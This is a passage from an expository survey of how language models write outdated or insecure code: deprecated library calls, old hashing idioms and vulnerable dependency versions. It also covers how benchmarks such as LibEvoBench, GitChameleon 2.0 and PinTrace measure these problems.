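Current coding agents show a similar effect. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. When the agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated insecure ones, the share of correct and secure results fell by an average of 3.4% compared with working alone. When they filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects that contained very similar code elsewhere, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. The size of the effect seems to depend a lot on how closely the existing code resembles the task.

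Ignorance explains little of this, since the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Such explanations are weak evidence of what produced the code, but these are consistent with the experiment, which changed only the code's surroundings.

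### A gap that gives no sign of itself

A model with a search tool can find the current rule, but only if it uses the tool. The need to search is obvious when a user asks about last night's election, but less obvious when a user asks for a login page, because that request mentions no date or event and the model can write a complete, fluent answer from its training data.

A search triggered only by low confidence can miss outdated practices. In the worked example, the model gives the old practice a probability of 91.7%, which looks like confidence, and the figure would be higher still if the norm had changed after the cutoff. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect conflicts between old and new facts from models' internal activity, but their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better detector may be possible, but theirs could not reliably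 identify when a newer answer was available.

Developers can train a model to decline questions about recent events, with mixed success. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last detected drop, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, although both had instructions to admit when they didn't know. GPT-OSS-120B also gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the one its developer states. This training also concerns questions that are visibly about events, not requests for routine advice.

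Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US limits and expressed no uncertainty. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's detected cutoff. The EU rule doesn't bind American factories, so the answer was not necessarily wrong for every user, but nothing in it would have prompted a European user to check. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may also fail to recognise that such a question depends on the date.

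### What later training could correct

After next-token training, developers usually train a model further on how good its answers are. In *preference training*, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *reinforcement learning* on code, the model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and training makes programs that pass more likely. Both can lead the model to favor a practice that is less common in the corpus, because neither rewards it for matching the most common one.

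Preference training helps only if the judges know the current norm and notice when an answer follows the old one. A judge who last read about passwords in 2015 may prefer a policy that requires password changes every 90 days because it looks more thorough. This suggests that preference training will correct well-known reversals sooner than obscure ones, though that is an inference from how the method works, not a measured effect.

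Running the code checks an answer against the software instead of the judge's memory, but the result depends on which version the developer installed. With PyTorch 1.13 or later, calls to `torch.lstsq` fail, so training will discourage its use. With versions 1.9 to 1.12, both `torch.lstsq` and its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`, work, so testing the answer gives no reason to prefer the new function. With versions before 1.9, `torch.linalg.lstsq` fails, so training will teach the model to avoid the current function.

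Reinforcement learning also trains the model only on its own attempts. If each attempt has an 8.3% chance of using the new practice and the model makes eight attempts at a problem, there is about an even chance that none uses it. If all eight pass the tests, the results give no reason to prefer one over another.

A security standard is harder to teach this way than a removed function, because a login page that stores passwords with MD5 will still register users and let them in. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes a real case from libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, where the model had to write code to read the dimensions of a GIF file. With four kinds of surrounding code that lacked a check for zero dimensions, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed every test but could be exploited by a zero-width GIF in every run. When the prompt included the check from another image reader in the same library,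 the model copied it and the code was secure in every run. A reward based on the ordinary tests would have been the same for both versions.

Developers can write tests that check whether code follows the current standard. The web tasks that Sun and colleagues used include attacks that inspect the stored data for plain-text passwords or weak hashes, and code that uses MD5 would fail such a test. But someone has to know the standard, write the test and revise it when the standard changes. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) reports that in earlier work, teaching models API changes by reinforcement learning took two to three times as long as a common form of fine-tuning and needed extra work on the reward.

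Current models have nevertheless dropped some outdated practices. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared model-written code with highly voted but often dated answers on Stack Overflow. The models used secure patterns more often and avoided many of the older omissions, but they introduced a different problem by leaving passwords, keys and placeholder settings in the code. The comparison can't separate the effect of later training from that of better-chosen training data.

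## Testing a model for outdated code

To test a model for outdated code, a tester lists known changes, writes prompts in which those changes matter, and checks whether the model uses the old or the new form. The hard part is deciding which form is correct, since a call that is current in one version of a library can be obsolete in the next.

### A dated list of changes

Release notes are a good starting point for a test because maintainers announce their changes there. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, had a language model read the release notes of eight Python libraries and record the library, version, function name and a description for each change. They sorted the changes into deprecations and removals, modifications of existing functions, and new functions. Two members of the team then independently checked every entry, partly to catch changes that the model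 had misread, and 270 entries remained.

They also dropped any deprecation for which they could find no documented replacement. This makes scoring easier, but the resulting list can't show whether a model avoids deprecated functions that have no successor.

A list for finding outdated practice should also record where each change applies and when the old form is still right. Three changes from earlier sections would look like this:

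| Old form | New form | When it changed | Where the new form applies | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.gels(B, A)` | `torch.lstsq(B, A)` | August 2019, PyTorch 1.2 | PyTorch 1.2 to 1.8 | From 1.9, `torch.lstsq` is deprecated too |
| `torch.lstsq(B, A)` | `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` | June 2021, PyTorch 1.9 | PyTorch 1.9 or later | Projects pinned to an earlier version |
| `getCurrentHour()` | `getHour()` | Android API level 23 | Phones at level 23 or later | The branch of an app that serves older phones |

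Without the last column, a tester would mark the careful Android developer's "else" branch as a mistake.

### Prompts and scoring

Surrounding code affects whether a model writes the old or new form, so a test needs several prompts for each change. For the least-squares function, an old-style prompt could be an unfinished program that already calls `torch.qr`, and a new-style prompt could be the same program with `torch.linalg.qr`. A neutral prompt would contain only the request, without code. It shows the model's default, which matters most to someone starting a new project.

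The tester can then repeat the neutral prompt twice, naming a version from before the change and then one from after it. The correct call is `torch.lstsq` for PyTorch 1.8 and `torch.linalg.lstsq` for 1.13. A model that gives the same answer both times isn't adjusting its code to the version, even if that answer is the newer call.

Searching the output for the function's name is an unreliable way to score it. Python programmers can write `from torch.linalg import lstsq` and then call plain `lstsq`, so the scoring program has to trace each short name back to its library. It also has to check the arguments, because `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` uses the new name with the old argument order.

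It therefore helps to score the choice of function separately from whether the code works. Ashik and colleagues first counted the answers that used the new form, even incorrectly, and then measured how many of those ran. The two scores can differ widely. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gave models 328 Python problems, each tied to a particular library version, and ran the answers against tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 called all the functions in the reference solution in 52.8% of its answers, more than any other model in the main comparison, but only 40.8% of its answers passed. OpenAI's o1 called them all in 42.1% of its answers, but 51.2% passed because some answers solved the problem with different functions.

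Finally, the tester should split the results by whether each change came before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. This helps to show whether a failure came from missing information or from older examples outweighing the new practice. Stated cutoffs can be months off, so the tester should leave out changes close to the date. Published tests often cover only one side of the cutoff. Ashik and colleagues used changes released after December 2023 so that their models would not have been trained on them, while Misra and colleagues used versions from 2014 to 2023 so that most of their models would have been.

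### The founding study

Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement of deprecated functions in model-written code. They collected 247 pairs, each a deprecated function and its replacement, from the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, using versions released since January 2019. They then searched public code for functions that called either member of a pair, and kept the 145 pairs for which they found examples of both.

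The researchers turned each example into a prompt by deleting the line with the call and everything after it, then had the models write the next line. This gave 28,125 prompts, which were old-style if the original code used the deprecated function and new-style if it used the replacement, with no neutral prompts. The seven models ranged from a version of CodeGen with 350 million weights to GPT-3.5, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

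The study's two measures are simple ratios. Let *N* be the number of prompts, *D* the number of completions that use the deprecated function, and *R* the number that use its replacement. Then

plausibility = (*D* + *R*) / *N*

deprecated usage rate = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

Plausibility was low, between 9% and 23% across the models, because there is often more than one sensible next line. A completion that called an unrelated function counted towards neither *D* nor *R*, even if it would have worked. The deprecated usage rate is therefore a share of the completions counted in *D* or *R*, not of all completions. CodeLlama-7b, a coding model from Meta, had a rate of 34.2%, but it wrote the deprecated function in only about 8% of all its completions.

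### Why the headline rate depends on the mix

Over all the prompts, the seven models had deprecated usage rates of 25% to 37%. These figures combine two very different situations, as the results for CodeLlama-7b show:

| Prompts | Number | Plausibility | Deprecated usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-style | 9,022 | 21.6% | 86.9% |
| New-style | 19,103 | 24.3% | 12.1% |
| All | 28,125 | 23.4% | 34.2% |

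The overall rate is close to the new-style one because there are more than twice as many new-style prompts. If both sets were the same size, the rate would be

(0.216 × 0.869 + 0.243 × 0.121) / (0.216 + 0.243) ≈ 0.47

The model would behave the same way, but the headline figure would be 47% instead of 34%. The same calculation gives 79% for a programmer whose files are nine-tenths old-style and 19% for one whose files are nine-tenths new-style.

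The mix of old and new prompts can change which model looks better. StarCoder2-3b's overall rate is 34.4%, slightly higher than CodeLlama-7b's. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, StarCoder2-3b's rate would be 45% and CodeLlama-7b's would be 47%.

The mix of libraries also affects the overall result. PyTorch accounts for 21 of the 145 pairs but supplied more than half of the old-style prompts. The models' rates were roughly 50% to 70% for PyTorch and mostly below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn. A tester who wants one number should probably average the results for each change first, so that a few popular functions don't dominate, and then weight old and new contexts to match the code the model will work on.

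### What the models preferred, and where they struggled

A completion shows only which function the model chose, not how close the choice was. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of each name in the six models whose internals they could inspect. They gave the model a prompt, followed by the deprecated name one token at a time, and recorded the probability the model had assigned to each token. They did the same for the replacement. For a name made of tokens *t*₁ to *tₖ*, the log-probability is

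log *P*(name) = log *P*(*t*₁ | prompt) + … + log *P*(*tₖ* | prompt, *t*₁, …, *tₖ*₋₁)

They then compared the two totals for every prompt with a paired t-test, which checks whether an average difference could be due to chance. The deprecated names were more probable after old-style prompts in all six models, and the replacements were more probable after new-style prompts. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. But with thousands of prompts, even a small difference would pass the test, so the test doesn't show how strong the preference was.

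Simple renamings were the hardest changes for the models. When a function moves to a new place in the library and people use it much as before, the surrounding code gives little hint of which name to write. Wang and colleagues also calculated how much the names in old-style and new-style code overlapped in each library, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Transformers, a library for language models, the overlap was 0.67 and the deprecated usage rates ran from 40% to 100%. In NumPy, the overlap was 0.06 and the rates were below 20%.

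The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only eight libraries, and Transformers contributed just 163 prompts. Seaborn, a charting library, doesn't fit the pattern well, since it had the lowest overlap and rates of 20% to 60%. Renamings are easy to correct automatically. Wang and colleagues did this with ReplaceAPI, which inserts the new name and has the model rewrite the rest of the line.

The study cites the 2021 replacement of `torch.lstsq` as an example of a change that left the parameters the same, but the new function takes them in reverse order. The scoring checked only the function's name, so it would miss code that passed the arguments in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine deprecated parameters and that their Python results may not apply to other languages.

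### Testing 29 versions at once

A test built around pairs of functions always treats the same function in each pair as outdated. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models know what each version of a library contains. It covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, chosen because public projects pin them most often.

To build the answer key, they compared the official documentation index for each version with a list of the functions they found after installing it. A function counted as present only if it appeared in both, and the two sources left 3.4% of the entries unresolved. They called a function *stable* if it had the same signature, or list of parameters, in every version they covered. All others, including functions added or removed between versions, were *evolving*. The share of evolving functions ranged from 33% to 71% across the libraries.

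The benchmark has about 124,000 items across three tasks. In *API calling*, the model fills in a missing call in code from a real project. In *API identification*, it names a function from a description. For example, given "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform", the path `scipy.fft.` and the version 1.7, it should answer `ifht`. In *signature recall*, the model writes the full parameter list of a given function in a given version.

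The API-calling task has four levels of help. At the first level, the model gets only the code. The second adds a description of the missing function, with its name removed, and the third adds the library version. At the fourth, the model gets the function's name and version and has to supply the arguments.

Adding the description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version produced no measurable gain for any model family, although it changed some of the models' answers. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had found much the same in an earlier test covering more than 300 libraries, scored mainly by matching text. Given the import lines, GPT-4o filled in a missing name correctly 71.2% of the time when the prompt named the version and 71.0% when it didn't.

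The documentation given to the models described what the missing function does, which indicates what the programmer was trying to do. It did not include the function's current parameters or a notice that something had changed. The gain from documentation therefore shows that models can often identify the right function when given the code's purpose, but not that documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

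### Right function, wrong version

Cipollone and colleagues sorted wrong answers by looking them up in the version tables. An *invalid* answer is a real function in the requested version, but not the right one. An *unknown* answer does not appear in any version they examined. An *anachronistic* answer exists in another version of the library but not in the requested one.

Models rarely named an anachronistic function. On evolving functions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 1.1% or less of its answers in every library and task. This doesn't mean that the models knew the versions well, because when they failed, they tended to name common functions that exist in nearly every version, and such answers count as invalid rather than anachronistic.

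Version confusion was easier to see in the parameters. In signature recall, 4.0% to 6.3% of the parameters that GPT-5.5 wrote for functions with changed signatures belonged to a different version, depending on the library. The range was 4.6% to 6.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.7% to 10.8% for Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model. These figures include parameters that are too new as well as too old, so only part of the confusion is outdated practice.

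When models wrote calls in real code, far fewer of their parameters were anachronistic. A programmer can leave out most optional parameters, and the models seem to have left out those they had lower confidence in. Testing only finished programs can therefore miss gaps that appear when a model has to list every parameter.

### The SEUS score

Cipollone and colleagues combined the results into a *Software Evolution Understanding Score*, or SEUS. For each version, let *S* be a model's score on stable functions and *E* its score on evolving ones. Their harmonic mean is

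*B* = 2*SE* / (*S* + *E*)

This is closer to the lower of the two scores than an ordinary average would be, so a model can't make up for poor results on evolving functions by doing well on stable ones. For each library and task, the score is then

average of *B* − 0.5 × (standard deviation of *E*) − 0.5 × (anachronism rate)

The standard deviation measures how much *E* varies from version to version. The anachronism rate covers only evolving functions. SEUS is the average over all libraries and tasks.

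| Model | Stable | Evolving | Variation penalty | Anachronism penalty | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 52.6 |

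For GPT-5.5, the harmonic mean of 92.3 and 86.1 is 89.1, and subtracting both penalties leaves 85.5. The published score is slightly lower because it is the average of harmonic means calculated separately for each version.

Cipollone and colleagues tried 25 combinations of penalty weights, including zero for both penalties, and the order of the models hardly changed. The ranking is therefore robust to the choice of weights, but SEUS mostly measures how accurate a model is. Someone choosing a model for an old codebase would learn more from the score on evolving functions in the version they use.

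The gap between stable and evolving functions also widened in newer releases. On PyTorch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.6 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones in the oldest version and 11.5 points lower in the newest. The three Qwen3.5 models, which differ in size but share their training data, declined almost in parallel. The larger models scored higher overall but had the same trouble with recent changes.

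The newest releases are also closest to the models' cutoffs, so missing data could explain the decline. Cipollone and colleagues argue against this by noting that scores on stable functions did not fall, but this is weak evidence because a model can learn an unchanging function from old code alone. Their better evidence is that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have stated cutoffs later than every version in the test, and the gap still grew. They conclude that scores depend on how much code people had written for each version by the time of training, which fits the account of training in the previous section. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one could still explain part of the decline.

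### Testing without tools or reasoning

In the main experiments, the models answered in one step, without a search tool, access to the installed library or reasoning beforehand. This setting may seem artificial because programmers now often use models that have all three.

Cipollone and colleagues defend testing a model on what it writes from memory. They argue that even a coding agent writes most of its calls this way, often hundreds in a single file, and has no reason to look up a familiar call that still runs.

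Turning on reasoning for the PyTorch tasks raised three models' scores, but the gap still widened towards newer releases. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points with reasoning, compared with 7.5 to 24.8 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, with its gap in the newest release falling from 11.5 to 10.9 points. With reasoning on, naming the version now helped a little on evolving functions, by 1.7 to 2.8 points depending on the model.

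Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, each of which included the version, but never used it. The model was instructed to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged a search. An agent in a real project can also read the installed library's files and run the program.

Running its code helps a model fix mistakes that cause errors. When Misra and colleagues showed models the error message from a failed test and let them try again, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. A deprecated call that still works produces no error message. Tests without tools are a fair guide to what a model writes by default, but they probably overstate how often calls that fail outright would remain if the model could run its code and try again. Cipollone and colleagues leave testing complete agents to future work.

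### When the newest form is wrong

Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 dependency files from public projects and found many pins to versions several years old. A test that always rewards the newest form would penalise a model for writing code that works in those projects.

One problem in *GitChameleon 2.0* is to calculate a Bessel function in PyTorch 1.9.0, using PyTorch's special functions if that version has them and another library otherwise. Misra and colleagues date the `torch.special` module to version 1.10, so their reference solution calls SciPy. A model that wrote `torch.special.i1` would be following current practice, but its code would fail in version 1.9.0.

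In a similar problem, the function was available in PyTorch 1.10, but a coding assistant with web access did not find this out after several searches. It implemented the mathematics itself, using an approximation that was not accurate enough to pass. The best models of mid-2025 solved about half of the 328 problems without help, and none of those tested with documentation reached 60%.

The same issue affects the deprecated usage rate. Wang and colleagues did not tell the models which version a project used, and some of the real projects that supplied their old-style prompts may have predated the replacement. Some of the 86.9% on old-style prompts may therefore be correct behaviour, though the published figures don't show how much. The 12.1% on new-style prompts is better evidence of a fault, since the original code already used the replacement.

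### When working code is outdated

Running a program with the right library versions solves the problem of pinned projects, but it can hide deprecation. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes VersionExec, a benchmark that checks each program under both an older and a newer version of its libraries. Its developers removed every task whose solution passed under both, because such tasks don't reveal a version-specific failure. That is reasonable for a compatibility test, but it discards cases where an old call still works even though the maintainers want people to stop using it.

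*LibEvoBench* has a similar limitation. It treats a function as present as long as the documentation lists it and the library contains it, even if the documentation carries a deprecation warning. If a project pinned PyTorch 1.9 and still called `torch.lstsq`, the benchmark could therefore use that deprecated function as the correct answer.

One way to test for outdated code is to score the same kind of task under two policies. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a lenient policy, which allows deprecated functions as long as they work, and a strict policy, which allows only functions that the maintainers still support. Only 82 code-generation problems are suitable for the strict policy, compared with 335 for the lenient one, so the strict results will be less precise.

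A tester can also write a test that requires the current practice. In a *GitChameleon 2.0* problem for seaborn 0.13.0, the model has to draw a chart with a certain amount of smoothing. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the deprecated parameter `bw`, and the test rejected the answer with a message to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. The answer might have passed a check that the chart appeared, and it would have passed a check of the function's name, because only the parameter had changed.

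All of these tests fix the library version in advance or take it from an existing project. In everyday use, a model may also choose the version, and an outdated choice can bring in known security flaws along with old functions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) measures this choice separately.

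## Insecure idioms and vulnerable library versions

Some outdated code is also unsafe. An *insecure idiom* is a common coding pattern that experts now know to be unsafe, such as hashing passwords with MD5. A model can also choose a sound function but use it from an old library version with a known security flaw. Researchers have measured both problems, but most of their figures also include mistakes unrelated to outdated code.

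### Outdated security and plain mistakes

Programmers once had good reason to use the hash function MD5, but experts have considered it insecure since 2004, according to *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026), because practical attacks can find two inputs with the same hash. Older encryption code often hides a message's contents without detecting whether someone has altered it, while current practice adds *authentication*, a check that reveals tampering. Python's `yaml.load` performs *deserialization*, which turns stored data back into objects a program can use. It used to let a malicious file run commands by default, so programmers now use `yaml.safe_load` for files they don't trust.

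Writing a password directly into a program's source code was never good practice, and neither was pasting a user's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. A model that does these things has learned a common mistake rather than an outdated standard. Current documentation can correct an outdated standard, but it will add little about mistakes that older documentation already warned against.

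Security benchmarks rarely separate outdated practices from those that were never secure. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) sorts the flaws that 21 studies reported in model-written code into ten categories. Injection, in which unchecked input becomes part of a command, appeared in 17 of the studies. The cryptography category includes both broken algorithms and predictable random numbers, which were never suitable for making keys. A model could stop using every outdated algorithm and still score badly on many of these benchmarks.

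### A standard updated halfway

For *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal gave seven AI tools the same 81 Python tasks and checked the resulting 567 programs for 12 kinds of weakness. The tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024. None of the programs used MD5 or another broken hash function. Programs that loaded stored data used safe functions such as `yaml.safe_load`.

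Many programs, however, hashed passwords with plain SHA-256, in lines like this one:

```python
hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The line follows the advice to abandon MD5, but not the advice to use a slow hash function made for passwords. It also lacks a salt, which many of the programs included only when the task asked for it. A possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the general advice to replace MD5 with SHA-256 appears in far more text than the specific advice about passwords.

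The absence of MD5 is encouraging, but the models had few chances to use it. Only eight of the 81 tasks focused on protecting passwords, and some of those named bcrypt. The results for safe loading are hard to reconcile. Morkonda and colleagues found that no program used an unsafe loading function, yet GPT-4o, which they used to detect some of the weaknesses, reported 20 cases of unsafe deserialization.

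Most of the 995 flaws were simple mistakes. The largest group was 381 cases of exposed information, and 69% of these came from web programs with debug mode left on. Debug mode helps developers find errors, but on a public site it can let an attacker run code on the server. Another 210 cases involved poorly protected passwords, mostly ones stored or compared as plain text.

### Old idioms in real conversations

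*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied code that people had requested from ChatGPT for their own purposes. It collected 82,843 conversations containing code, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used a scanner to search the code for known insecure patterns.

The scanner flagged 54 (about a fifth) of the 264 conversations with code that used hash functions. Most of the problems involved MD5, SHA-1 (also outdated), or encryption without authentication. The scanner also flagged 30 Java programs for unsafe deserialization. All 30 seemed vulnerable when the researchers read them, and ChatGPT had not mentioned the risk in any of the conversations.

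Compared with Morkonda and colleagues' results, these figures suggest that later models used MD5 less often, but the two studies differ too much to establish a trend. Real users may have asked for MD5 or pasted in code that already used it. The scanner also flagged MD5 in general, including harmless uses such as finding accidental duplicate files. In Python, 33 programs triggered the general MD5 rule, but only two triggered the rule for MD5 used on a password.

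C and C++ programs are harder to classify. About 15% of them used functions such as `scanf`, `strcpy` and `gets`, which can write past the end of the memory a program has set aside. Generations of programmers learned these functions as the ordinary way to read and copy text, and safer alternatives now exist for most uses. But the older functions were always risky, and careful programmers had to add their own checks. The scanner flagged the functions themselves, so its count includes some programs that used them safely.

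Human-written code gives models plenty of bad examples to learn from. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic function. The 2026 paper found the same patterns of misuse in model-written Rust code. Uncorrected Stack Overflow answers are another source of bad examples.

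### Asking for secure code

Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested whether the wording of a request affects the security of the generated code. They wrote 150 cryptographic tasks in Python, each in three versions. The neutral version asked for production-ready code without mentioning security. The secure version stated good practice, for example by forbidding MD5 and SHA-1. The insecure version suggested a plausible shortcut, such as turning off certificate checks "for compatibility". Seven models wrote five programs for each prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether each program had at least one vulnerability.

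| Model | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 74.2% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 64.0% | 77.1% |

Asking for secure code lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 points compared with the neutral prompt. The secure prompts often removed the flaw they named, but the programs still had others. Forbidding MD5 by name is therefore probably a better way to avoid it than asking for "secure code".

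The table counts a program as vulnerable if GPT-4o found at least one of 58 types of vulnerability, so it does not show how often the models followed outdated standards. Some types, such as MD5 and encryption without authentication, reflect changed standards, but the list also includes hard-coded keys and keeping a password in memory for too long. Authentication failures were the most common group, so outdated encryption probably accounts for part of the total. Manolov and colleagues checked 210 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and found that about 86% were correct.

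Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested several instructions on five newer models, using 1,126 real prompts. Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help. For most models, listing the specific problems that the scanner had found in the original code worked best. However, their score was the average severity of the flaws, so a model could improve it by adding many minor flaws while keeping the same serious ones. The score therefore can't show whether old idioms became rarer.

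Models may hold more information about secure practice than these instructions bring out. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) measured how each model's internal activity differed between secure and insecure versions of a program, using 48,000 pairs that differed in one cryptographic choice. It combined these differences into a single direction and added it to the model's activity as the model wrote new code. This raised the share of secure choices by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points across five models, without changing their weights.

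### Functions that are unsafe only in old versions

Sometimes the right function is unsafe because the user has an old version of the library. Maintainers often fix a security flaw without changing how programmers call the function, so the same line of code is vulnerable in one release and safe in the next.

*APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot recommended vulnerable or outdated functions. The prompts were based on descriptions in official documentation, and each tool answered every prompt ten times. For 30 individually listed flaws, the affected function appeared in an average of 83% of ChatGPT's answers and 57% of Copilot's. The rates were 23% and 16% for 221 deprecated functions, and 52% and 32% for 402 functions that maintainers had removed or whose usage they had changed.

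The highest rates are the least worrying, because they mostly show that the tools answered the question asked. For example, one prompt asked for code to "load pickled pandas object from file", which nearly names pandas' `read_pickle`, the function Copilot suggested. Bai and colleagues argue that a model should consider which library version the user has, because many developers don't update their libraries. That is a fair point, but upgrading the library would usually be better than avoiding the function.

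The results for `yaml.load` are better evidence about an old idiom. Copilot used it in every answer and ChatGPT in none, though both were widely used assistants from the same period and the danger was well known.

Lists of outdated functions can themselves contain errors. Bai and colleagues describe Copilot's recommendation of `ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2` as insecure and cite two attacks on encrypted web connections, BEAST and POODLE. Those attacks exploited weaknesses in older protocols, not in the design of TLS 1.2. Python has deprecated this way of selecting the protocol, but that doesn't make TLS 1.2 unsafe.

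### Which library versions models choose

A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* examined whether models choose library versions with CVEs. Its benchmark, PinTrace, consists of 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow from 2020 to 2025, which involve 267 libraries. Ten models answered each question in two modes. In *inline* mode, the prompt told the model to put a version next to every library it imported:

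```python
import requests  # version==2.31.0
```

In *explicit* mode, the models wrote a separate `requirements.txt` file, where Python projects usually list their dependencies. The prompt asked for versions there too, but the models often left them out. The researchers compared the versions with a vulnerability database from February 2026.

| Model | Libraries with a version, inline | Tasks with a CVE, inline | Libraries with a version, explicit | Tasks with a CVE, explicit |
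|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 6.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.9% | 55.7% | 45.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 36.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |

Across all ten models, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks in inline mode included at least one library version with a known CVE. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% were rated high or critical.

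*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* presents these as results for versions that the models specified, but it also counts libraries for which they gave no version. The researchers assigned those libraries the newest release available in February 2026, and some of the newest releases had CVEs too. In explicit mode, GPT-5.4 named a version only about 176 times, yet 281 of its tasks counted as vulnerable, so at least 105 of them must have been counted because of a version that the researchers filled in. This method probably also explains why Django 6.0.1, which was too new for most of the models to have seen, appears among the vulnerable choices of all ten.

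The main inline result holds despite this problem. Four models specified a version for more than 90% of libraries, so the researchers had few to fill in, and those models' rates were 46.2% to 52.1%. The lowest rate in the study, Qwen3-30B's 36.7%, is much less informative because that model specified a version for barely a quarter of its libraries.

In inline mode, 11% of the version strings did not match any published release. For example, several models repeatedly specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, whose releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. This kind of mistake makes the installation fail, so the user at least finds out about it.

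### Frequency as well as ignorance

The models chose the same library versions surprisingly often. Requests, a library for fetching web pages, has more than 50 releases, but version 2.31.0 accounted for 75% of the versions the models gave for it. Version 3.14.0 accounted for 73% of the choices for Django REST framework. Models from different companies made the same choices, which suggests a common cause in public text.

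The versions the models chose were also old compared with their training data. The median version predated the training cutoff by 9 to 31 months, depending on the model. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they belong to Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose cutoffs the researchers obtained by asking the models. A model can be wrong about its own cutoff by years, as GPT-OSS-120B was. GPT-5.4 has a published cutoff of August 2025, and its median version was about 16 months older.

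These lags would be expected if models choose versions by how often each appears in training text, because a recent release has had little time to accumulate mentions. The reported cutoffs for Kimi K2.5 and the three Qwen models range from April 2024 to January 2026, but the median version each model chose dates from between March and July 2023.

Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the distinct CVEs in the library versions it chose were public before its cutoff, so warnings were often available in time. These percentages count CVEs rather than tasks, and they don't show whether the training data included the warnings.

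Frequency is probably only part of the explanation, because security notices are also hard for a model to apply. A notice typically gives a range, such as "all versions before 2.32", while a dependency file contains an exact version, such as `requests==2.31.0`. A model trained on both may still fail to connect them and write the familiar version number.

In 2023, developers had good reason to move to version 2.31.0 of the Requests library, which fixed CVE-2023-32681, a flaw in 2.30.0 and many earlier releases. Researchers later found other flaws in 2.31.0, so a model that recommends it today is giving outdated security advice.

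### What a listed CVE means for the user

A library version with a CVE does not always put the program at risk. The flaw in Requests 2.30.0 could leak the password for a proxy server, so it matters only to programs that connect through a proxy with a password. PinTrace therefore treats the presence of a CVE as an upper bound on what an attacker could exploit. It also covers only libraries with at least one CVE on record, so the rates don't apply to Python libraries in general.

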